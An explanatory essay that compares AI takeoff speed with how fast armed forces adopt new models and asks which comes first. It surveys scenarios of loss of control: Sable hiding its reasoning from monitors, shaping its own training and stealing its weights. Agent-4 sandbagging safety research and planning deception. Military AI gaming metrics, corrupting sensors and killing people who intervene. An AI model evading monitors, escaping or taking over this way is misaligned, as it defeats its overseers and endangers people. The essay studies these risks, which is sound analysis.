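# How takeoff speed determines whether military integration precedes dangerous AI capability

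## What takeoff speed, dangerous capability and military integration mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond human ability. Its speed is how long that takes, and expectations range from months to a decade or more. Militaries also take time to put a new model to work after a laboratory builds it. How these two durations compare determines whether an earlier, weaker model is already running in military systems when a laboratory first runs a model that could escape its developers' control. This affects who has to deal with the dangerous model and what that model can reach.

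People use almost every word in that question in more than one way, so the definitions need some care.

### Measures of takeoff speed

The best-known measure, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds these durations roughly in line with common usage but adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. For example, if a system writes better code than most programmers but plans experiments worse than a student, it is unclear whether the takeoff has started.

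A six-month takeoff and a five-year takeoff are very different prospects for a defence ministry, yet both are "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. Usage has also changed since 2014, and forecasters now commonly count anything under a year as fast. From here on, *fast takeoff* means days to about a year. *Gradual takeoff*, which many writers call slow takeoff, means several years or more, with each improvement in use before the next large one arrives.

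Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test, based on economic growth, in a 2018 essay. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any year of doubling sits inside some four-year span in which output at least doubles. At 3% a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest growth in history by a wide margin.

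The test is based on the idea that powerful AI will have slightly less powerful predecessors, and that people will use them. Critics object that regulators and cautious customers could keep economic output growing near its usual rate while capability advances rapidly inside laboratories, and that humans could lose control before any change appeared in the statistics.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast from a group that writes AI scenarios, measures takeoff by the time between named milestones rather than by reference to human-level AI or the economy. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, a system able to replace an AI project's entire coding staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it more plainly as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.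 Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can fully automate AI research because its "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, matches that of the best human. The last is artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecasters look for an intelligence explosion between the last two milestones. An intelligence explosion is acceleration caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. In the forecasters' simulations, a fast takeoff usually requires a feedback loop in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Better AI systems choose better experiments, which speeds up the next improvement, but good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the second effect is stronger,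 the explosion can stall until the project obtains more computing power.

Milestones are more precise than "human level", but less precise than they look, because nobody has a settled way to measure the gap between the best humans and the median professional. AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. Since August 2026 it has also stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered slowdown would lengthen the actual takeoff without making the forecast wrong.

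### One future, two speeds

Whether a takeoff counts as fast or gradual can depend on the milestone it is measured from. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "takeoff" for the time from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence and beyond, leaving out the stretch that begins with the Automated Coder. Suppose a laboratory builds an Automated Coder, takes four years to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher because its experiments have to queue for scarce chips, and reaches superintelligence eight months later. This takeoff is gradual if counted from the Automated Coder, at four years and eight months, but fast on METR's usage, at eight months.

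Economic measures can differ from technical ones even more sharply. A LessWrong post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, splits the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. If the AI part starts small, it can grow smoothly for years and barely show in the total until it is about to dominate.

A takeoff can count as fast on Christiano's test even if the AI part of the economy grows at a constant rate. If that part starts at 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%, total output is up only 16% after two years. The first year in which output doubles begins a few weeks later, before any four-year doubling has finished, so the takeoff is fast. If the AI part triples each year instead, a four-year doubling finishes first and the takeoff counts as slow. AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold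 a year for several years. The group expects a slowdown and estimates the current rate at five to seven times a year, which would still count as fast in this example. Revenue is a crude stand-in for output, and no company has kept up such growth at the scale of the world economy.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions of takeoff speed. They note that the definitions differ on how fast a takeoff is if capability jumps inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. Capability would then rise quickly, but the economic effects could still be gradual.

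The milestone approach is best suited to estimating the time until a dangerous model exists, because that depends on capability inside laboratories. Christiano's test is closer to the question of military integration, because it checks whether people have put weaker systems to wide use before the strongest ones exist.

### Existence, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of their report, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. The researchers say they had to correct invented citations. That is a reason to be careful with the report's individual facts, but its main framework is easy to judge on its merits.

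It separates three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. *Societal transformation* begins when the ability measurably affects things like productivity, labour markets or national security at a significant scale. One forecaster who expects artificial general intelligence by 2030 and another who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

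The length of the gaps is disputed. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months. Both precedents could apply to an army at once. Putting a chatbot on an officer's laptop resembles the spread of ChatGPT, while rebuilding a headquarters so that its planning depends on a model looks more like rewiring a factory. The report adds that a sufficiently capable AI system might help overcome the obstacles to its own deployment, a possibility neither precedent covers.

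Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, including before or without any public release, and it comes between the model's existence and its wide deployment. For example, AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's Mythos Preview to April 7, 2026 and its internal deployment to February 24, six weeks earlier. In an internal survey that April, Anthropic employees estimated that the model sped up their coding about fourfold, though the forecasters suspect that employees overestimate such numbers. Even a smaller speed-up matters, because a laboratory that uses its newest model to build the next one is running the loop that an intelligence explosion requires, and it can do so while outsiders have no access to the model.

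Military use is a form of operational deployment, but it can happen separately from public release. An army might receive a model years after consumers do, or a government might get early access to a model that the public never sees. The *integration lag*, the time a military needs to adopt a model, therefore starts when the model first exists inside the laboratory, not when it is released to the public.

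### Dangerous capability and loss of control

Takeoff, as defined above, concerns ability at research and at cognitive work in general. A *dangerous capability* is a narrower ability that would be sufficient for an AI system to cause catastrophic harm or resist human correction, whether or not it would do so. Sarma and colleagues argue that such capabilities may arrive before general intelligence, however it is defined. A system could be extremely good at breaking into computers and still have obvious gaps elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that require stronger protections when a model reaches specific dangerous capabilities, even if it lacks general intelligence.

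Whether military integration comes first depends on when the first dangerous capability arrives, which could be well before superintelligence and perhaps before the takeoff has properly begun.

*Loss of control* is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. Not every serious accident meets this definition. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server without permission. If the laboratory's staff notice, delete the copy and retrain the model, humans are still in control. If copies are running on machines that nobody can find, humans have lost control of that system. Military dependence on AI can create a borderline case. A headquarters might be able to switch off its planning model at any time, but doing so in the middle of a war would leave it without the information and plans it relies on to fight. The officers could formally stop the system but might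 not be able to in practice, and it is hard to say exactly when such dependence becomes loss of control.

A model with a dangerous capability may never use it. But control is at risk from the time the capability arrives, so that is the date to compare with the timetable for military integration.

### Four levels of military integration

*Military integration* is the use of an AI model in armed forces, and it has four levels. The examples below are hypothetical.

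| Level | Example | What the model can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A defence ministry signs a contract for a commercial model, and a few approved staff have accounts | Little beyond the material that those few people give it |
| Routine staff use | Logistics officers use the model every day to summarise reports and draft supply requests | Paperwork, and the judgement of people who rely on its summaries |
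| A place in planning or targeting systems | A model ranks possible targets from drone footage, and an officer approves or rejects each one | The options that commanders see, and the order in which they see them |
| Authority over forces | A model sends interceptor drones against incoming missiles without waiting for a person's approval | The weapons themselves |

The boundaries between the levels are somewhat blurry. If an officer approves a hundred targets in ten minutes, the third level has in effect become the fourth. Armed forces also don't have to go through the levels in order. A navy could let software handle a narrow defensive task while its staff officers still have no chatbot.

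Because integration has different levels, "the military already uses AI" and "the military has not integrated AI" can both be true. A minister who says that the forces use AI may be thinking of thousands of staff accounts, while a critic who says that integration has not happened may mean that no war plan depends on a model. They agree about the facts but are describing different levels of integration. Sometimes they are also discussing different technologies. Image-recognition software in an older weapon is AI, but it is weak evidence of whether that military can absorb this year's most capable general model.

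A claim about military integration therefore needs to specify both the level of integration and the *capability generation*, meaning a frontier model, or group of models, clearly more capable than the one before. An army may use a two-year-old model everywhere without using the current one at all.

### The comparison and why the order matters

The integration lag is the time from a model's first existence inside a laboratory to its military use at a stated level, so a single model can have up to four lags, one for each level. If a weaker model's lag is shorter than the time between its first existence and that of a model with a dangerous capability, the military will already be using the weaker model at that level when the dangerous capability appears. If the lag is longer, the dangerous capability appears first.

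Takeoff speed determines only part of the time available for military integration. Models that exist well before takeoff have years to reach military users, even if the takeoff itself lasts only a few weeks. A fast takeoff may leave too little time to integrate the last few generations, which are closest in ability to the dangerous model. Someone can therefore consistently believe that takeoff will be fast and that armed forces will already use AI widely when it happens, but that AI would be old.

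The order matters partly because it determines which institution is in charge when control is first at risk. If dangerous capability comes before military integration, a company's engineers, security staff and executives are responsible. They can stop a training run without military approval, though competitive pressure may make them reluctant to do so. Outsiders may know little about the danger. Sarma and colleagues note that some observers find fast progress inside laboratories with slow diffusion particularly worrying, because the outside world would see little of the capability gains until the developers decided to deploy. If integration comes first, military commanders and defence ministries share the decision to stop, and they have their own secrecy rules and adversaries who might exploit a shutdown.

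The order also matters because it affects what a dangerous AI can reach. A model in a laboratory can reach the laboratory's computers, its code and the copies of itself stored there, plus whatever the internet allows, while a model in a targeting system can influence the use of force. If integration comes first, the model in the targeting system is by assumption not the dangerous one, but a later model could inherit its connections. A military that integrates one model builds interfaces, trains staff and writes procedures around it, and a supplier can then offer the next model as a replacement. If the armed forces accept replacements quickly and with little testing, a dangerous model could take over connections that officers approved for a much weaker predecessor. If each replacement has to go through the whole approval process again, the old model's connections give the new one much less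 of a head start.

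## The case that fast takeoff loses control inside the laboratory first

Before a model can help plan or fight a war, someone has to buy it, approve it, connect it to military systems and train people to use it. Many who expect a fast takeoff argue there would be no time for this. They think the first AI system able to escape human control would exist only on its developer's computers, while armed forces were still using much older models. The argument has six steps.

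1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research. This is an empirical claim, and a developer can check it against its own records.
2. Progress inside the developer speeds up, so that advances that used to take years take months. A developer can measure how much AI speeds up its research today. That the speed-up will feed on itself is an inference.
3. The developer keeps its strongest models for its own research. Release dates show what companies have done so far, but what they would do during an intelligence explosion is a guess about incentives.
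4. Few officials know what those models can do. This is an empirical claim that outsiders can hardly test, because of the secrecy it describes.
5. Military procurement cannot keep up. Procurement records show how long armed forces take now. That they would not hurry in an emergency is an inference.
6. The first model with a dangerous capability therefore arises in the laboratory, and could escape control there, before any force could field it or its closest predecessors. This is an inference from the other five.

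Secrecy and withheld releases make the conclusion more likely, but it could hold without them. Suppose an army needs two years to put a model into its planning systems, and a developer needs one year to get from a harmless model to a dangerous one. The dangerous model would exist before the army had finished integrating the harmless one, even if the developer published every model on the day it finished training.

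The steps also don't show that humans would lose control, because they only establish where the dangerous model would be. Loss of control would require the model to act against its developers and the developers to fail to stop it. Speed does not make a model hostile, but it leaves staff less time to notice hostility and gives them more reason to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

### From Good's machine to Sable

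The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

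Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, though his reasoning doesn't depend on the date. A weakness in that reasoning is that testing a new design takes equipment and time as well as intellect, and a machine that thinks faster does not automatically get more of either. In *The coming technological singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

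Bostrom, who credits Good with perhaps the first statement of the scenario, made the mechanism more precise in *Superintelligence*. He expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its ability. If the difficulty stays constant, ability doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, ability grows linearly and there is no explosion. Each doubling comes sooner than the last only if improvement gets easier.

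Bostrom also argued that in a takeoff lasting minutes to days, people would have almost no time to deliberate, so the outcome would depend on preparations they had already made. A takeoff lasting most of a year, which also counts as fast here, would leave time for meetings and emergency orders, though perhaps not for a procurement programme.

Nobody has settled how the difficulty behaves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and treated the growth from using intelligence to produce more intelligence as an open problem.

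Twelve years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, told a story about the danger in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 AI chips to work on mathematical problems. During the run, Sable's reasoning shifts into an internal language that Galvanic's monitoring cannot interpret. Galvanic had validated its safety measures against earlier models, according to passages from the book quoted in a retelling by the video channel AI in Context. Sable also words its answers so that the next day's training will reinforce particular habits of thought in future copies. Days later, Galvanic releases the model to corporate customers. Copies on the customers' networks coordinate, steal the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes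 up the model) and set up an instance that nobody monitors.

The military plays almost no part in the Sable scenario. SuperSummary's chapter summaries mention armed forces once, where Sable cannot reach some military AI laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. Sable does its harm through a virus and uses no army's weapons.

The book therefore supports the conclusion of the fast-takeoff argument by a different route. Galvanic sells its best model instead of withholding it, and the sale lets the model escape. The intelligence explosion comes after the escape, because Sable at first cannot improve itself without risking a change in its own goals. It becomes superintelligent three years after leaving the laboratory, which is slow by most definitions. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that they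 chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible and taken the story straight to superintelligence.

In both versions, the company can no longer stop what it built within days of the overnight run. No army could approve a model in that time. If a model can become dangerous in one jump, armed forces may not have used anything close to it, even in a gradual takeoff. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return, "in a sense", at the moment when people in Galvanic's laboratory carry on despite warning signs. Loss of control in the strict sense comes later, when copies of Sable are running on other companies' computers with nobody watching.

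### *AI 2027* up to its branching point

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models speed up the company's own research. The team regarded 2027 as the most likely year for these events but gave later median dates, which it has since revised, though the order of events matters more here than the dates.

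In late 2025, OpenBrain finishes Agent-1, which is particularly good at helping with AI research. It releases Agent-1 a few months later, once competitors have caught up with its previous public model. In late 2026, the US Department of Defense quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration. American forces are therefore using AI before dangerous AI exists, but only to a limited extent and without the newest models.

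Agent-2 follows in January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. That is a dangerous capability, though the team has no evidence that Agent-2 would use it. OpenBrain decides against a public release. The only people who know everything the model can do are the immediate team, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen government officials, and the Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company.

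In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the Department of Defense and other agencies. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability, since thousands of copies could search for weaknesses faster than defenders could respond. The President decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract. Chinese agents then steal Agent-2's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team. The six steps don't account for theft, which lets a government acquire a dangerous model without procurement. In the story, China uses its copy mainly to speed up its own AI research.

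By March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which fully automates coding. The President sees an early version in a briefing, but America's allies don't. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as external, so the agreement doesn't cover unreleased models. In August the President asks whether it is completely safe to integrate the AIs into military command-and-control networks. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. By then, six months have passed since defence officials first saw Agent-2.

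Agent-4 appears in September and is better at AI research than any human. It also has goals its developers did not intend, because its training rewarded success at tasks much more reliably than honesty. OpenBrain uses 300,000 copies of it for research and has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. The evidence against it is indirect. Agent-3 monitors Agent-4, and when it adds random noise to copies of the model, they do better on some tasks in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Other tests find signs that it is reasoning about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve the model, while the company's leaders worry about a Chinese rival two months behind.

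In October, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story splits into two endings there, and in one of them the government deploys OpenBrain's systems throughout the military.

Up to this point, the scenario mostly matches the fast-takeoff argument. The hostile model exists in a company's data centre before deep military integration, while officials are still asking whether any AI belongs in command networks. But the scenario does not show the final loss of control coming first, because humans have not clearly lost control yet. The committee could still order a shutdown, though the system it would shut down also guards the company's computers.

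### Why developers might withhold their best models

Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's prose, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI companies probably won't release many new models in the middle of an intelligence explosion because they would rather spend the resources on "exploding faster". Chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. A company loses little by serving customers while research advances slowly, but it loses much more if the same chips could bring the next model forward by months.

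Developers may have other reasons to withhold a model. OpenBrain says it is keeping Agent-2 back because the model is dangerous, but Kokotajlo and colleagues put "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision, because the company also wants to concentrate on its own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, also examines why developers might cut back external release. It was published by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

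Withholding a model from release lengthens the integration lag. If a developer keeps a model to itself for six months and an army then needs a year to adopt it, the lag is eighteen months. The same delay also spans more progress as research speeds up. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress ten times faster than it would without AI. Because algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress and computing power for the rest, overall progress is about five times faster. In July, four months after Agent-3, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker relative. Those four months amount to about twenty months of ordinary progress. By September, with algorithms improving fifty times faster than they would without AI, four months would equal about eight years of ordinary progress if the gains continued, although Kokotajlo and colleagues expect them to run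 into limits soon.

In its summary, *AI 2027* describes the public as already months behind internal capabilities. Anthropic's six-week gap with Mythos Preview is evidence of a short delay, from a period when no company had automated its research. It doesn't establish that a company would hold back its best model for a year.

A lab could also withhold a model from the public while giving the armed forces access. A defence ministry could ask for access under its existing contract, and a few hundred accounts would use few chips. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to defence officials, which gives them less access than an account would.

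Keeping a model unreleased also weakens outside oversight. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that many developers' safety policies concentrate on testing a model before its public release. Like crash tests for cars, this makes sense when the main risk is to the consumer, but a model that a company uses internally can be dangerous before it has any consumers. A rule that takes effect at release never applies to a model that is never released, which is how the British institute stays uninformed in *AI 2027*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* includes the case in which a company applies a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, to its own AI research. Control could then fail without outsiders seeing any warning sign.

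### Whether products and revenue would show it first

A common objection is that the acceleration would show up in products and revenue long before any model became dangerous. AI research takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, which developers fund with money from customers or from investors who expect customers. Businesses also want to buy the coding tools that speed up AI research. If each stage of the acceleration has to pay for the next, armed forces can be among the buyers at every stage.

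The objection is right about the early stages. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's actual revenue has grown about tenfold a year. Competition can also force a release, as when OpenBrain puts out Agent-3-mini because rivals have released models close to the automated coder it had in January. Withholding a model therefore works best for a company that is far ahead.

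Alexander's reply concerns the later stages. He separates the bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as limited computing power, from those that slow the use of AI, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If both are strong, each small improvement in AI automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, which allows the next improvement, and the takeoff lasts decades. Alexander thinks computing power limits progress less than it seems to, because smarter researchers can use the same chips more efficiently. A takeoff could then happen almost entirely in software, while the economy outside the data centre barely changed.

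Sceptics respond that discovering better algorithms requires experiments, and experiments require chips. The *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander argues that these modest gains would compound into a takeoff of about a year. The survey answers are weak support for such a large conclusion, especially as the researchers were guessing about a situation they had never been in. People can misjudge even the help they already have, as Anthropic's employees may have done with Mythos Preview.

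The disagreement is ultimately about how many rounds of improvement a developer can get from the chips it already owns. If every round needs more chips, it also needs more money, and customers will probably see each generation before the next is built. If several rounds need no new chips, revenue could rise sharply beforehand without any of it coming from the last few models, which are the ones that matter for control. The early growth would help armed forces adopt older models but give them no experience with the dangerous one.

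### Whether governments would already be inside

Another objection is that more than a few officials would know, because governments watch technologies that could decide wars, and a company building one would have defence officials in its offices long before the takeoff. Alexander accepts much of this. He expects AI to frighten people with its hacking before it frightens them with biological weapons, and says governments will face intense pressure to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare. He doesn't expect full nationalisation, but he thinks AI companies will end up in the same category as uranium miners.

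*AI 2027* also shows how a government could be inside a laboratory and still know very little about its models. By the summer of 2027, OpenBrain has military personnel on its security team, a defence contract that requires security clearances, and an agreement with officials on an emergency shutdown system for its data centres, but most of these measures protect the models from China. The President has to ask the company whether its systems are obedient, and the company has the most to lose by admitting that they are not. Company researchers and their AI monitors find the evidence against Agent-4, and officials learn how serious it is only after the leak.

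Officials may also share the company's reasons to continue, since a pause could hand the lead to a rival country. Alexander expects the AI's safety to depend on company insiders. He grants that the national security state would have a chance to object, but doubts that it would. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that concerns about internal deployment would remain under soft nationalisation, in which a government takes substantial control of a developer without owning it.

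These replies support the claim that control would fail in the laboratory, but only partly support the claim that no armed force would have the model by then. Officials in the building could arrange military accounts on the day a model passed its tests, whatever the company decided about public release. That would eliminate the delay caused by withholding release and much of the delay from contracting. The military would still need time to connect the model to its planning and targeting systems, but a government that believed it was in a race might shorten that too.

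## The case that gradual takeoff puts each generation in military hands first

If takeoff lasts several years, armed forces could acquire each model through ordinary contracts and testing and still have it in use before its successor exists. A model able to escape human control would then appear when armies already relied on one only slightly weaker.

### Christiano's argument from weaker predecessors

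In the 2018 essay that proposed his growth test, Christiano also explains why he expects the slower kind of takeoff. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, he argues, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so the world would already be transformed by the time the most powerful AI arrived.

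Christiano's argument is mostly about incentives. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have justified raising half as much for an AI that could merely transform it, because that AI would earn six months of enormous profits. Christiano expects investors to see this coming and spend heavily. He also expects the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion to start weakly, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it.

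Human evolution is the best-known counterexample to gradual progress. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no advanced technology, which suggests that a small change in design can produce a huge jump in ability. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimps for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as possible, so they should find any easy gains early.

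When the two debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that the precursors must matter. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits causes some average number of others to split. The reaction dies away if that number is 0.999 but grows until something stops it if the number is 1.001. The first reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a nearly identical predecessor, perhaps an hour older, that produced no useful power. If AI has a similar threshold, the model just below it could be too weak to interest an army or exist too briefly for an army to buy it.

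Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Successive AI models have so far attracted paying customers, as we would expect from his argument about incentives, but that is weak evidence against a threshold that developers have yet to reach.

### From paying customers to armed forces

Christiano's 2018 essay is about which AI systems will exist and which will be worth paying for. He includes military power among the things a slightly weaker AI would provide. The steps from there to armies that field every generation extend his argument and are not in the essay.

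This argument requires a defence ministry to want a slightly weaker model now rather than wait for a better one. That is the easiest condition to meet, because a ministry that waited would be exposed to any rival that didn't. The developer also has to sell the model, which is likely over several years of competition unless one company gets far ahead.

The armed forces then have to put the model into use before a laboratory builds a clearly better one. Whether they can depends on procurement and training, and Christiano's argument gives little support for thinking they will. He does expect more powerful AI to be quicker to deploy than today's, with intermediate systems falling in between. Yudkowsky replied that most of the delay comes from regulation and bureaucracy, which a somewhat better model does not remove.

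Finally, the military has to let each new model inherit the old one's connections instead of starting the approval process again.

Even if all of these steps hold, the dangerous model would exist first in a laboratory, like every other model. But armed forces would already be running its immediate predecessor, perhaps connected to weapons, and would be expecting an upgrade.

### How an army could slip out of control

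Christiano described where this could lead in two speculative pieces. *What failure looks like* (2019) considers failures other than a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. His first worry was that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they care about. Police systems might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. An army that rewarded its systems for reported readiness could have the same problem. Christiano thought some states might try to slow down but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

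Christiano's second worry was that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would behave well for as long as that won them more influence. They would stop once society had become too dependent on automation to recover if many systems failed together, and Christiano thought this would probably happen during a crisis such as a war. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored, and their attempts to respond fail for the same reason. They keep their rank, but the automated institutions beneath them no longer obey them.

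In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), defence contractors use AI to design drones, and the US Department of Defense uses it to decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Drone warfare becomes too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the systems by results. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine. Engineers respond by also checking satellites and other indicators. Each fix addresses a known trick but makes the system harder to understand. Eventually automated contractors build the army, automated procurement systems buy it, and even the humans in charge cannot understand it.

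People in the story could still shut everything down at this stage. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. A whole country in peacetime now faces the same problem as a headquarters that dares not switch off its planning model in the middle of a war. Later the machines corrupt the sensors meant to reveal trouble, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

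Christiano did not present this as his central forecast. The story assumes that aligning AI is somewhat harder than he expected and that society handles AI more competently than he expected, and he placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It allows roughly three years between a "kind-of-weird" world and explosive change, which felt a bit fast to him, and his own guess was three to thirty years. He thought a much slower takeoff would make the story significantly less frightening, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

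Rivalry explains much of what happens in both stories, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside put it at the centre of their account of military AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argued that states might accept a greater risk of shared catastrophe to avoid their own defeat, much as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War. A government could recognise the danger of handing decisions to machines and do it anyway because it expected its enemies to do the same.

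In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that requires neither a hostile model nor a war. States respond to their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. A state with an automated army needs fewer willing soldiers, so it has one less reason to care what the population wants. This differs from loss of control as defined here, because a few leaders might still be able to stop or replace every system, though everyone else would have much less say over whether they did.

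These accounts describe how control could be lost but give little evidence of how likely any of it is. They also leave out some obvious ways to resist. Two rivals could agree to keep humans in charge of particular weapons, or a general who distrusted the machines could keep part of the force able to operate without them.

### *AI as Normal Technology* and the demand for reliability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions are usually much slower and more careful about handing power to systems they don't understand than the failure stories assume. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations then learn to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect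 AI to take decades to transform society, even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

They think the limits are strictest where mistakes are costly. They surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test for every situation they might meet. In internal tests, a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, seemed highly accurate, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results included credit for diagnoses that doctors had already made.

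Narayanan and Kapoor call the distance between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap". AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered its games in a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

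The same reasoning is somewhat reassuring about armed forces. A mistake in choosing targets can kill an army's own soldiers, so officers might adopt each new model quickly for paperwork and slowly for weapons. By the time a model had any authority over forces, they would know its faults. Military integration could then come before dangerous capability without giving much power to untested systems.

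Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this argument. They agree that military AI is a concern but leave it out of their essay. The omission matters because several of their speed limits come from outside the organisation that wants to use the technology. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for instance, and new curbs on trading followed the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. Armed forces do much of their own testing and can grant themselves exceptions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, contends that people are already using talk of an AI arms race to justify a faster military rollout, which often contradicts the safety and reliability standards for other high-risk technologies.

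A targeting model has almost no real battles to learn from in peacetime, which should make officers cautious. War provides plenty, but it also gives officers a strong reason to accept an unreliable system if they think using it is better than being overrun.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since replied to critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they say that Scott Alexander mostly talked past them. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which leaves many points at which to intervene. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system. The guide also separates their economic argument, which is about slow adoption, from their safety argument, which is mainly that people can control AI without first aligning its goals with theirs. To them, such control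 doesn't seem particularly hard. They say someone can coherently accept the economic argument and doubt the safety one.

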